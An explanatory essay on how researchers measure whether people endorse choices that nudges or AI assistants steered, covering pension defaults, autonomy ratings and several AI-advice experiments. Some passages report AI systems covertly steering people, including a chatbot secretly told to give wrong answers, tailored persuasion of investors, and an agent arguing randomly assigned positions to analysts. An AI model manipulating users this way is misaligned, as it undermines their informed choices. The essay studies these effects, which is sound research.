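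An assistant could easily break this rule. For example, an employee who would always choose A may end up surer of her choice if the assistant spends ten minutes praising A than if it praises B. If 95% of people like her endorse A when the assistant favours it, instead of 90%, they account for 38 of the 50 points. That leaves 12 for the moved choosers, whose true rate is then 48% rather than 56%. Each extra percentage point of endorsement among those who always choose A lowers the moved choosers' rate by 1.6 points, because the always-A group is 1.6 times as large.

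The error can also go the other way. When the researcher explains what the assistant was doing, an employee who would choose A either way may resent having been steered to A, but may feel pleased to learn that she resisted a steer to B. If this lowers endorsement of A among those who always choose it to 85% in the group steered to A, the true rate among the people the steer moved is 64%. Researchers can't avoid the problem by withholding the explanation, because reflective endorsement requires telling people about the steer.

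Huber and Mellace offer a partial check in *Testing instrument validity for LATE identification based on inequality moment constraints*. The group steered to B shows directly that 90% of the people who always choose A endorse it. The group steered to A gives only a range for the same quantity. Of the 50 points of endorsement in that group, at most 25 can come from people the steer moved, so between 25 and 40 come from people who always choose A. This means that 63% to 100% of those who always choose A endorse it. The data pass because 90% falls inside that range, but they would also pass in both of the cases above. With a yes-or-no question, the check is equivalent to testing whether the formula gives an answer between 0% and 100%.

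The conventional method sometimes gives impossible answers in practice. When Imbens and Rubin estimated the returns to high school education, using quarter of birth as a stand-in for random assignment, the method implied negative numbers of people at many levels of earnings. Ruling out negative numbers changed the estimated returns considerably.

### People who would endorse either plan

The same subtraction works for plan B. When the assistant favours B, 53% of employees choose and endorse B, compared with 33% when it favours A. Dividing this 20-point difference by the same 25 points gives 80%. So 56% of moved choosers would endorse A if the assistant led them to A, and 80% would endorse B if it led them to B.

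These percentages describe the same population and add up to 136%, so at least 36% of moved choosers would endorse whichever plan they were steered to. Out of 100 moved choosers, 56 would endorse A and 44 would not. Even if all 44 are among the 80 who would endorse B, the other 36 of those 80 would also endorse A. The true figure could be as high as 56%, if everyone who would endorse A would also endorse B.

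| What a moved chooser would endorse | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Either plan, whichever they got | 36% | 56% |
| Only A | 0% | 20% |
| Only B | 24% | 44% |
| Neither | 0% | 20% |

A bigger sample wouldn't narrow these ranges, because each employee gives a verdict after only one of the two steers. Imbens and Rubin give the example of a trial in which 50% of patients improve on one treatment and 60% on another. These results would occur if the second treatment helped everyone the first does plus another 10% of patients, but also if 40% of patients improved only on the first and 50% only on the second. Imbens and Rubin argue that a patient choosing between the treatments rarely needs to know which is true, since the two success rates are enough. The difference matters for questions about an individual, such as whether a patient who died after taking a drug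 would have survived without it, or whether Marcus would have been just as content with the other plan.

Among moved choosers who endorse A, at least 36 in 56, or 64%, would have endorsed B as well. Their approval is genuine in the sense that they have seen both plans and know about the steer. But it can't show that the assistant was right to favour A, because an employer who steered them to B could have cited their approval too. They are like Sunstein's patient, who agrees with whichever advice the doctor gives.

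Comparing the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. The share of moved choosers who would endorse only B is 24 percentage points larger than the share who would endorse only A, however many would endorse both. This is some evidence that B suits the group better by their own standards, and the employer would not have found it by asking only people steered to A.

Some people in the overlap may be rationalising whichever pension they ended up with, while others may sensibly stand by either because both are decent. The bound is the same in both cases, so it shows that their endorsement doesn't discriminate between the plans, but not why. If every moved chooser had one settled preference and endorsed only the plan that matched it, the two rates would add up to exactly 100%. A total below 100% would mean that some people would endorse neither plan. With rates of 40% and 35%, for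 example, at least 25% would regret their choice whichever way the assistant had steered them.

### What Goldin and Reck found about real pensions

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American health care and insurance firm from Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's well-known 2001 study of defaults. Until April 1998, new employees joined the pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically at 3% of salary unless they opted out. Under both systems, it added 50 cents to every dollar employees saved, up to 6% of salary.

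Of the new employees who had to sign up, 49.1% joined the plan, compared with 85.9% under automatic enrolment. So 63.2% were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan (0.491/0.632). The other 36.8% were moved choosers, whose enrolment depended on the default.

The date these employees joined, rather than random assignment, determined whether they were enrolled automatically, and the two cohorts were not identical. According to the appendix, 37% of the 5,702 people who joined under automatic enrolment were under 30, compared with 31% of the 4,185 who joined earlier, and more of them were on low pay. Goldin and Reck regard the cohorts as similar enough, and some of their estimates compare only employees of the same age, pay, sex and race.

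Consistent choosers' preferences also varied between groups. Most staff under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred not to enrol. They might have been short-sighted, in which case the consistency principle fails for them. Or, like Dana, they might have expected to leave before the employer's contributions became theirs, which took two years. The evidence favours the second explanation. Across demographic groups, the share who preferred to enrol closely tracked the share still at the firm two years later, with a fitted line accounting for over 90% of the variation.

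Nobody had asked these employees whether they endorsed their choice, so Goldin and Reck had to infer what those the steer had moved wanted. Their answer depends heavily on their assumptions.

| Assumption | Moved choosers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity only | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Moved choosers are no keener on enrolling than consistent ones | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
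| Moved choosers want the same as consistent ones | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent choosers of similar age, pay, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| People override the default only if it matters enough to them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

Simply assuming that moved choosers resemble consistent ones is hard to defend here, because groups with more consistent choosers also contained more people who wanted to enrol. The highest earners were about 40 percentage points more likely than the lowest to choose consistently and, among those who chose consistently, about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. Matching employees on age, pay, sex and race accounts for these differences, but two people who match on all four can still differ in how much they understand about pensions.

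The last row comes from a model in which rejecting the default takes effort, so people keep it when they have little to gain by switching. The model's estimate for moved choosers is almost 15 points below the matching estimate, although both use the same enrolment records. Researchers can't tell from those records which estimate is closer to the truth. Asking moved choosers directly avoids this guesswork but requires assuming that the steer doesn't change endorsement among everyone else, which researchers can at least partly check.

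Goldin and Reck also propose an experiment that would reveal more about moved choosers. Researchers randomly vary something that affects how easily a frame sways people but not what they want, such as time pressure or having to memorise a ten-digit number. In a made-up example, making the decision easier raises the share who consistently choose the first option from 40% to 45%, and the share who consistently choose the other from 35% to 50%. So 20% of people become consistent, and only a quarter of them prefer the first option. An employer could try this by giving a random half of the staff an extra week and a session with a financial adviser. This would reveal the preferences of staff who become consistent with more time and advice, but not of those who would still follow the assistant.

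### When people do the opposite

Owen dislikes software that pushes him, so if the assistant had favoured B, he might well have taken A. Goldin and Reck call people like him, who violate monotonicity, frame-defiers. Owen goes against the assistant whichever group he is in, so researchers mistake him for a consistent chooser. Experiments on resistance to nudges, discussed later, are relevant to how common frame-defiers are.

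Suppose 5% of employees are defiers like Owen. The totals in the pension experiment then imply that 35% always choose A, 30% always choose B and 30% are moved choosers. The share of consistent choosers who prefer A barely changes, from 53% to 54%. Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring defiers can only pull this figure towards 50%, so an option that appears to have a majority among consistent choosers does have one.

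The choices alone don't cap the share of defiers at 5%. It could be as high as 35%, in which case every remaining consistent chooser would prefer A. The share of all staff who prefer A could then be anywhere from 5% to 100%, compared with 40% to 65% under monotonicity. Without monotonicity, Goldin and Reck can say only that at least 35% of employees at the insurance firm preferred to enrol. Most people could prefer an option that only a minority chose under both frames.

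Defiers take A only when the assistant favours B, so the 14-point difference in the endorsement formula is the share of employees who are moved choosers and endorse A, minus the share who are defiers and endorse it. If all the defiers, who are 5% of employees, endorse A, then 19 of every 30 moved choosers do, or 63%. The rate can't be lower than 50%, because 36% of employees choose and endorse A when steered to B, but only 35% always choose A, so at least 1% must be defiers who endorse it. For B, the range is 77% to 83%. The minimum share of moved choosers who would endorse either plan falls from 36% to 27%, so a few defiers weaken the finding but don't overturn it.

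De Chaisemartin (2017), in *Tolerating defiance?*, considers monotonicity implausible in many studies of treatment effects. If there are defiers, the usual estimate is a difference between the effects in two groups, and it can be negative even when the treatment helps both. But the estimate remains meaningful under a condition weaker than monotonicity. In the pension case, it is enough that some 5% of the staff are moved choosers who endorse A at the same rate as the defiers. The two groups then cancel out, and the 56% applies to the remaining moved choosers, who are 25% of the staff.

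Researchers can look for defiers by checking subgroups. If the steer towards A lowered A's share among, say, engineers, some engineers must have defied it. Goldin and Reck ran this check at the insurance firm and found that automatic enrolment raised participation in every demographic group. This result is consistent with monotonicity but doesn't prove it, because moved choosers could outnumber defiers in each group.

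## What autonomy and satisfaction ratings can show

To apply the endorsement formula, researchers need to ask each person whether they stand by their choice. Most experiments on nudges have instead collected ratings of how free people felt while choosing and how happy they were with what they picked. These ratings are quick to collect and easy to compare between groups. They also tend to stay the same when a nudge changes what people choose. This could mean that the nudge did people no harm, or that they were unaware of its influence.

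### The main rating scales

Nudge researchers mostly borrow their scales from other fields. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, measured autonomy with statements about physical exercise that they reworded to apply to decisions. To measure satisfaction, they used the Decision Regret Scale, which medical researchers developed for patients looking back on a treatment. The Decisional Conflict Scale, reproduced on UC San Diego's *Decisional Conflict Scale* page, also comes from medicine.

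| Scale | What people rate | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced autonomy | "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself" | Average of four statements, 1 to 5 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | Whether someone was trying to influence their choice | Average of four statements, 1 to 9; higher means more threat |
| Choice satisfaction | How content they are with the decision | One question, 1 to 9 |
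| Decision regret | "It was the right decision" | Five statements, 1 to 5; higher usually means more regret |
| Decisional conflict | "I feel I have made an informed choice" | 16 statements; higher means more conflict |

A person can rate both perceived threat and autonomy highly. Dana, who ignored the assistant's recommendation of plan A, might report that the assistant obviously tried to influence her and that she had complete control over her decision.

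The last four statements of the Decisional Conflict Scale come closest to measuring endorsement. People rate whether they feel informed, whether the decision shows what matters most to them, whether they expect to stick with it, and whether they are satisfied with it. Total scores usually run from 0 to 100, and someone who agrees, but not strongly, with every favourable statement scores 25. O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993) associates scores below 25 with carrying out the decision and scores above 37.5 with delay and doubt. A four-question version for busy clinics doesn't ask about sticking with the decision, so it is poorly suited to studying endorsement.

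Ratings also depend on when they are taken, because people are usually less sure before a decision than after it. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years*, a review of research with the scale, found that most studies did not report when in the decision process they measured conflict, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

A bigger problem for anyone studying steers is that people are rating their own knowledge. The original version, reprinted in *Appendix: the original Decisional Conflict Scale*, includes the statement "I know the benefits of each option". An employee who heard three sentences about plan A's fees and half a sentence about tobacco could sincerely agree with it. One-sided advice can therefore lower decisional conflict, and a researcher would record this as an improvement.

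### Checking whether a choice is informed

In 2001, the psychologists Theresa Marteau, Elizabeth Dormandy and Susan Michie published a measure of informed choice for prenatal screening that doesn't rely on women's own judgement of whether they were informed. Women answer factual questions about the test and rate their attitude to having it, and researchers record whether they go ahead. A choice counts as informed only if the woman knows the relevant facts and her action matches her attitude, whether she has a test she favours or declines one she doesn't.

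On the day he enrols in plan A, Marcus fails this test because he doesn't know what plan B offers. A satisfaction rating would miss this, because he could still give his choice full marks. If he then reads about B, decides he would prefer it, and never gets around to switching, he still fails because his action contradicts his attitude. A satisfaction rating might reveal that problem.

The measure can also give misleading results. Helen, who sensibly defers to an adviser, fails on knowledge although she endorses her choice. And if the assistant's warm description gave someone a favourable attitude to plan A, their attitude and action will match, so the measure won't detect the assistant's influence. Asking about attitudes to fees and tobacco before the chat, instead of attitudes to plan A after it, would reduce that problem.

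### Three experiments with default nudges

Much of the research on whether nudges threaten autonomy has asked people to judge written descriptions of them. Patrik Michaelsen, a psychologist at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to know how people experience being nudged. Michaelsen's thesis, *Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges* (2021), includes three online experiments run with Johansson and Hedesström on a combined final sample of 2,083 people.

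In the first two experiments, participants imagined moving into a new apartment and chose between green and standard versions of ten appliances. Each green appliance added a few dollars to the monthly rent. One group started with the green versions selected, one with the standard versions selected, and one had to answer yes or no for each appliance. In the third experiment, participants were paid 50 cents for taking part and made a real choice to keep a 20-cent bonus or donate it to hurricane relief. For some the default was to donate, for some it was to keep the money, and others had no default.

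Participants rated their autonomy, satisfaction and perceived threat to freedom on nine-point scales. The autonomy scale consisted of six statements about how much control participants had and how deliberately they chose.

| Experiment and condition | Green appliances or share donating | Autonomy | Satisfaction | Threat to freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: green default | 6.75 of 10 | 7.88 | 8.13 | 2.33 |
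| 1: active choice | 4.23 of 10 | 7.78 | 7.78 | 2.50 |
| 1: standard default | 3.38 of 10 | 7.55 | 7.72 | 2.16 |
| 2: green default | 7.46 of 10 | 7.84 | 7.97 | 2.36 |
| 2: active choice | 4.72 of 10 | 7.72 | 7.72 | 2.27 |
| 2: standard default | 4.14 of 10 | 7.49 | 7.57 | 2.35 |
| 3: default to donate | 44.4% | 7.92 | 8.02 | 2.95 |
| 3: active choice | 35.5% | 7.92 | 7.93 | 2.55 |
| 3: default to keep | 25.9% | 7.90 | 7.89 | 2.54 |

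The green default had a large effect on choices and almost none on ratings. In the first experiment, none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. In the second, people with the green default felt slightly more autonomous and satisfied than people with the standard default, perhaps because most people like to be green if it is easy. The one change with real money was that people whose default was to donate saw more of a threat to their freedom than the other two groups did, though their average was still only 2.95 out of 9. When asked about how the choice was set up, they objected hardly more than the other groups did.

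The first experiment excluded participants who could not report how the choice had worked, and people with the green default failed this question more often. That left 60 people in the green-default group and 115 in each of the other two. If the groups started out equal, about half of the green-default group was excluded. Some of these people were probably just careless. But others may well have followed the default without noticing that the green option was already selected, and a critic of nudging would most want to see their ratings. Clearer instructions made the group sizes more even in the second experiment, and the sizes were almost equal in the third.

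In the second and third experiments, half the participants read a disclosure before choosing. It explained that the format of a choice can influence people and in which direction it was likely to influence them. The disclosure had no detectable effect on choices. In the second experiment it didn't affect the ratings either, while in the third it lowered autonomy slightly, from 7.99 to 7.84, and raised perceived threat from 2.51 to 2.85. (Telling people only after they had chosen made them think worse of whoever designed the choice, according to another part of the thesis. Disclosure and revision get their own section.)

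However, when asked what the disclosure said, 134 of 355 people (38%) in the second experiment and 273 of 586 (47%) in the third answered incorrectly. The results for all participants therefore show the effect of offering a disclosure, which is useful for policy, but they show less about how people feel once they know what it says.

The people who passed the check are more relevant here. In the second experiment, those with the green default still picked 7.31 green appliances on average, compared with 4.70 under active choice, and the two groups rated their autonomy about the same (7.84 and 7.79). This is the best evidence in the three experiments that people can understand a nudge, follow it and feel fine about it, but it comes from fewer than 200 people making imaginary choices. In the third experiment, which used real money, 42.6% of those who passed donated under the donation default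 and 41.9% under active choice. Their autonomy ratings were also high, but the default had apparently changed hardly any of their decisions, so they had little reason to feel bad about it.

### Testing whether ratings are no worse

An ordinary significance test can't establish that a nudge has no effect on autonomy, because the study may have been too small to detect one. The smallest comparison in the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, or about 0.6 points on the scale, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

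In a *non-inferiority test*, researchers first set the largest drop they would regard as negligible, then check whether the data rule out a drop that big. Michaelsen and colleagues pooled the three experiments and compared people given the green or donation default with people given an active choice (1,350 in total). They set the limit at 0.102 standard deviations, or around 0.13 points.

The researchers could rule out a more than trivial loss of autonomy, by their standard. Nudged people felt an estimated 0.035 standard deviations more autonomous, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.072 lower to 0.143 higher. The researchers could also rule out a more than trivial loss of satisfaction, which was slightly higher with the nudge. Perceived threat to freedom was 0.128 standard deviations higher, and they couldn't rule out that this increase was more than trivial. So people noticed someone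 trying to influence them but, on average, didn't feel less autonomous.

The limit is strict by the usual conventions, but the researchers picked it because it was the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. They acknowledge that they had no independent argument that a smaller drop wouldn't matter.

More importantly, the test uses averages over everyone, but a default changes only some people's choices, so a nudge could pass the test while leaving the people it moved noticeably worse off. In the third experiment, which supplied over half of the pooled sample, the donation default raised donations by 8.9 percentage points over active choice. If only those extra donors felt less free, and each lost a full point of autonomy, the group's average would fall by 0.09 points, which is inside the limit. They would have to lose about 1.4 points each for the average to reach the limit.

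The subtraction from the previous section works for ratings as well as for endorsement. If the 65% of employees who take plan A when steered to it rate their autonomy at 7.7 on average, and the 40% who take A when steered to B rate theirs at 8.0, then the moved choosers' average is (65 × 7.7 − 40 × 8.0) / 25, or about 7.2. The 0.3-point difference between the two groups therefore implies a 0.8-point difference between moved and consistent choosers. As before, this assumes that the steer doesn't affect how the consistent choosers feel.

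Michaelsen and colleagues did not make this calculation, but they found that donors felt more autonomous and more satisfied than people who kept the money, and that the gap was about the same with the donation default as without it. If the default had produced many resentful donors, the gap should have been smaller with the default. This is weak evidence, though, because about 80% of the donors in the default group would probably have donated under active choice too.

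### Predicting how a nudge will feel

People expect nudges to bother them more than they seem to. Wachner and colleagues tested this with a choice that participants either imagined or actually made. Midway through a five-minute online survey, the researchers asked people whether they would do a longer version, which would take another five minutes for no extra pay. In the nudged groups, "Longer Version" was already ticked.

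The first study asked 451 people to imagine the choice and predict how they would feel. Those who imagined the ticked box expected to be less satisfied than those who imagined a neutral question (3.90 against 4.14 out of 5). They also expected less autonomy, but that difference could have been due to chance. The second study gave 454 people the real choice. The ticked box raised the share choosing the longer survey from 45% to 61%, but had no detectable effect on autonomy or satisfaction.

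In the third study, 1,322 people either imagined the choice or made it for real, and some were told how the nudge works. Among those who imagined it, expected autonomy was 3.90 with a neutral question, 3.78 with a ticked box, and 3.69 with a ticked box and an explanation. Only the 3.69 rating was significantly lower than the rating for the neutral question. People who made the real choice again reported no loss of autonomy, with or without an explanation.

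But in this study the nudge didn't significantly change people's choices. About 49% of people with the ticked box chose the longer survey, compared with 43% without it. A nudge that changes few choices is unlikely to make many people feel manipulated. The unexplained nudge did work among people who remembered the ticked box, and the researchers say their conclusions held in this subgroup. The explained nudge didn't work even in this subgroup, so the study can't show how people feel after following a nudge they understood.

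Wachner and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a general tendency to overestimate how much future events will affect us. That is plausible, and it would mean that surveys of hypothetical nudges exaggerate the harm. Alternatively, the people imagining the nudge may have understood it better, because they had only the question to consider and those who expected to mind had read how the nudge worked. Earlier research by the same team fits this second explanation. People expected a green-energy default to reduce their autonomy when the explanation mentioned that nudges usually go unnoticed. When the researchers left out that sentence, the expected loss was smaller and no longer significant.

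### AI advice that changes choices but not ratings

An AI assistant can steer people more actively than a ticked box can, because it can fit its arguments to the person. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested whether people rate an assistant lower for steering them. They asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with an AI, and rank them again. The researchers chose companies that were about equally attractive, so no ranking was clearly wrong. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought.

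For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their age, job, income, household and values. It might tell someone "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". This tailoring did not change the evidence or the recommended ranking. Separately, the AI matched its conversational style to personality for half the participants, but this had no reliable effect on their decisions.

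When the AI used personal context, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and people moved further towards the AI's ranking. Yet their opinions of the AI hardly differed. They rated the quality of its responses 5.86 out of 7 with personal context and 5.92 without, and judged its ranking almost equally correct (5.42 and 5.38). There was also no detectable difference in how much they trusted its competence or its ethics, how intelligent and likeable they found it, or how willing they were to use it again.

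"No detectable change" is a weaker finding here than in Michaelsen's experiments. Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the differences were negligible, but they set their limit after collecting the data, and at 0.4 standard deviations it was about four times as wide as Michaelsen's. Likeability failed the test even with that limit. If the extra 24% of people who changed their ranking had each rated the AI a full standard deviation lower, the average would have dropped by only 0.24 standard deviations, well within the limit. The seven ratings also covered only the adviser, not how autonomous people felt or how satisfied they were with their final ranking. And because the AI argued for a ranking in every group, the study can't show how steering itself affects ratings.

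An eighth rating, of how much the AI had influenced people's decisions, did rise with personal context, from an average of 4.46 to 5.20 out of 7. Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones and changed their rankings somewhat more often. People evidently had some sense of the AI's influence, but they didn't hold it against the AI, and noticing it didn't stop them from changing their rankings.

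Participants who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, and they also judged the ranking less correct. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that people shifted towards advice they doubted, which would be compliance without endorsement. But people who start further away have more room to move, and those who moved may not be the ones who doubted the ranking. To find out, researchers would need to take participants who started equally far from the ranking and compare the correctness ratings of those who moved and those who didn't.

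Ratings can also go up when decisions get worse. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot confidently give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8% figure, which overstates the chatbot's influence because many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer by themselves.

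Despite this, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Some of the extra confidence was justified, since they averaged about 51% correct across the accurate and faulty puzzles, roughly 5 points better than people working alone. But their confidence was nearly 12 points higher, and it wasn't significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

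In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were after every puzzle, and again confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct. Paying people for correct answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they were right raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a related effect, which occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. If AI advice removes doubt whether or not the advice is good, low decisional conflict after talking to an assistant is weak evidence that the decision was good.

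### Harmless or unnoticed?

Steady ratings could mean that the steer did not harm people's autonomy. If people are the best judges of whether they chose freely, their ratings are enough to show that they did. Many may have approved of green appliances or hurricane relief and treated the default as a reasonable suggestion.

The other reading is that participants couldn't tell that the default had influenced them. Michaelsen and colleagues discuss this as a possible "autonomy bias", in which people assume that their actions are their own unless they have strong evidence to the contrary. They reply that participants who understood the disclosure still felt autonomous, and that we don't normally question people's sense of being in control in everyday life. The first reply is weak because the default had little detectable effect on those participants in the experiment with real money. The second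 overlooks a difference between everyday life and an experiment. Because participants are randomly assigned to a default, we know that it changed some people's choices, and we can ask whether they know it too.

For defaults in small decisions, I would expect the harmless reading to be mostly right.

The stakes were low, most people had a mild preference for the favoured option or none, and they reported noticing some influence without objecting to it. The case is weaker for AI advice. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident while an unreliable chatbot was misleading them, and in Sabour and colleagues' manipulation experiment, most people called an agent helpful while it worked against them. Rahman and colleagues' participants don't clearly fit either reading, because they sensed the influence and their rankings still changed.

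The simplest way to help separate the two readings is to add a condition in which the assistant plainly overrides people, for example by enrolling them in plan A after they have picked B. If autonomy ratings fall in that condition but not with the ticked box, the scale can detect a loss of control, and steady ratings with the ticked box are stronger evidence that people still felt in control. If ratings stay near 8 out of 9 even when people are overridden, the scale is useless for this purpose. Ratings of threat to freedom have passed a similar check. Bruns and Perino found in 2019 that people saw a default as more threatening to their freedom than a recommendation, but less threatening than a mandate. Michaelsen's three experiments had no such condition for autonomy ratings.

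Researchers can also test directly whether employees recognise the assistant's influence. In the opposite-steer experiment, they could ask each employee which plan they would have chosen if the assistant had favoured the other one. The true share of moved choosers is 25%. If about 25% of employees say they would have switched, they have a fair idea of the assistant's effect, at least as a group, and their high autonomy ratings deserve some weight. If only 5% say so, most moved choosers don't know that the assistant changed their choice, and we can't use their ratings to judge whether they would mind.

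The most direct evidence would come from employees whose choices the AI changed and who understand how it steered them. Researchers could explain the steer to a random half of all the employees after they choose, check that they understood it, and estimate the ratings of those whose choices changed separately in each half. If the ratings held up among the informed, that would favour the reading that the steer was harmless, provided ratings on the scale had already been shown to fall in other cases. If they dropped only in the informed half, that would mean the ratings had been higher because employees didn't know about the steer.

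## Can people justify the choice in their own terms?

Ratings record how people feel about a choice, not why they made it. An employee who rates her satisfaction with plan A at 8 out of 9 may have worked out what it will cost her, or she may just have got used to it. Researchers can ask her to explain her choice. If her reasons mattered to her before she opened the chat, they seem to be better evidence than her rating that the choice is hers. But people also give sincere, fluent reasons for choices that had some other cause, and even for choices they never made, so researchers have to examine the reasons, not just check that people have some.

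### Why giving reasons is weak evidence

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose from four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and they cited differences between the stockings. An employee who picks plan A because it is at the top of the form could likewise say, and believe, that she picked it for the fees.

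In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they preferred, secretly swapped the photographs on some trials, and asked people to explain why they had chosen the face they had turned down. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. Later experiments reversed people's answers to moral questions. Participants noticed in a third to a half of cases, but others defended the opposite of what they had said.

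Wu tested whether the same thing happens when people judge text written by AI. AI companies pay people to do this because the judgements help train their models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. After half the choices, a new page showed them the answer they had picked and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the other answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned.

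One participant had preferred an answer that attributed the name "morning star" to the brightness of Venus. The page then displayed a different answer, which mistakenly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Wu checked all 200 justifications to see which answer people were describing.

| What the justification drew on | Share of swaps | Example |
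|---|---|---|
| The participant objected to the swap | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer they had really chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details that only the chosen answer contained |
| The swapped answer | 21% | Praise for "a clear list of steps" that only the swapped answer contained |
| Neither | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In about a third of cases, people described the answer they had chosen even though a different one was on the screen. Some trace of their real reasons had survived, but a reader could find it only by comparing the justification with both answers. Length and timing didn't help, because people wrote about as much and took about as long over an unnoticed swap as over a genuine choice. The vague justifications are harder to interpret because Wu traced only the swapped trials, so we don't know whether people are just as vague about choices they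 really made.

The 91% figure comes from conditions that make swaps easy to miss. Participants had nothing at stake, the text was unfamiliar, and many preferences were probably weak, since participants agreed with the existing ratings of the same answers only 56% of the time. Far more people would presumably notice a letter confirming the wrong pension. Eleven people reported at least one swap during the task, and another nine noticed without objecting and described the trick only in the questionnaire at the end.

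Steering also differs from swapping because the assistant's arguments may have caused the choice. The reasons people give for a swapped choice can't have caused it, because they chose the other option. If an assistant tells an employee that plan A has a low annual fee, and she gives that as her reason for choosing it, she is probably right. But researchers still don't know whether low fees matter to her, or whether she would have found the case for plan B just as convincing.

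Asking people for their reasons may change how likely they are to endorse a choice. Wu cites an experiment in which people whose preferences between faces had been manipulated kept those preferences in later choices, so someone who has just defended plan A could become fonder of it. To see whether the order matters, researchers can ask a random half of the employees for their reasons before asking whether they endorse the choice, and the rest afterwards.

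### Fifty analysts and an agent with an assigned opinion

The most detailed evidence on how people justify steered choices comes from the opposite-steer experiment with data analysts mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests the assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

Herdagdelen and colleagues recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that works out what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for farms that volunteered. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board had set the threshold at a gain of about 3%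 to 4%.

The analysts had to make four choices of method to produce an estimate, and each choice had two defensible options. The better option depends partly on what one wants to know. For instance, counting every farm equally suits someone who cares about the typical member, while giving big producers more weight suits someone who cares about total output.

A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each of these choices and for the final recommendation. Its instructions were to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin toss or the instructions. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share of analysts who followed the agent on each.

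| Choice of method | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% |
| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| Comparison | Adjust for differences between farms' productivity levels, or compare how much each group's productivity changed | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

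On average, analysts went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They chose a given option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If no analyst deliberately went against the agent, then on a typical decision 72% of them were moved choosers, who would have picked whichever option the agent favoured, and 28% would have made the same choice either way.

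Analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued for one abandoned it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed, so very few would have changed their minds without the disagreement. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, though an experiment with 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

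Afterwards the analysts explained their decisions. They remembered most of them accurately, so this was not choice blindness. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. (Some news reports, including Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, describe the 15% as people who said that their arguments came from AI, which is a narrower claim.)

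Both figures are easy to over-interpret. Some arguments are standard in the field. For example, an analyst who compares changes over time will probably say that this removes lasting differences between farms, whoever suggested the method. The 77% would be more informative if compared with the share of analysts who gave the same arguments after the agent had argued for the other side. Also, people asked why they used a method usually describe its merits rather than where they learned it, so the analysts' silence about the agent is not evidence that they were hiding its role.

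In the final questionnaire, 52% of analysts said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. Many of them may have been right that the agent's opinion on the recommendation hadn't decided it, because by that stage they had their own estimate to compare with the board's threshold. The agent's stance also had much less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The main analysis put the effect at 17 points, and TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this was not significant at the conventional level even in a one-sided test (p = 0.069).

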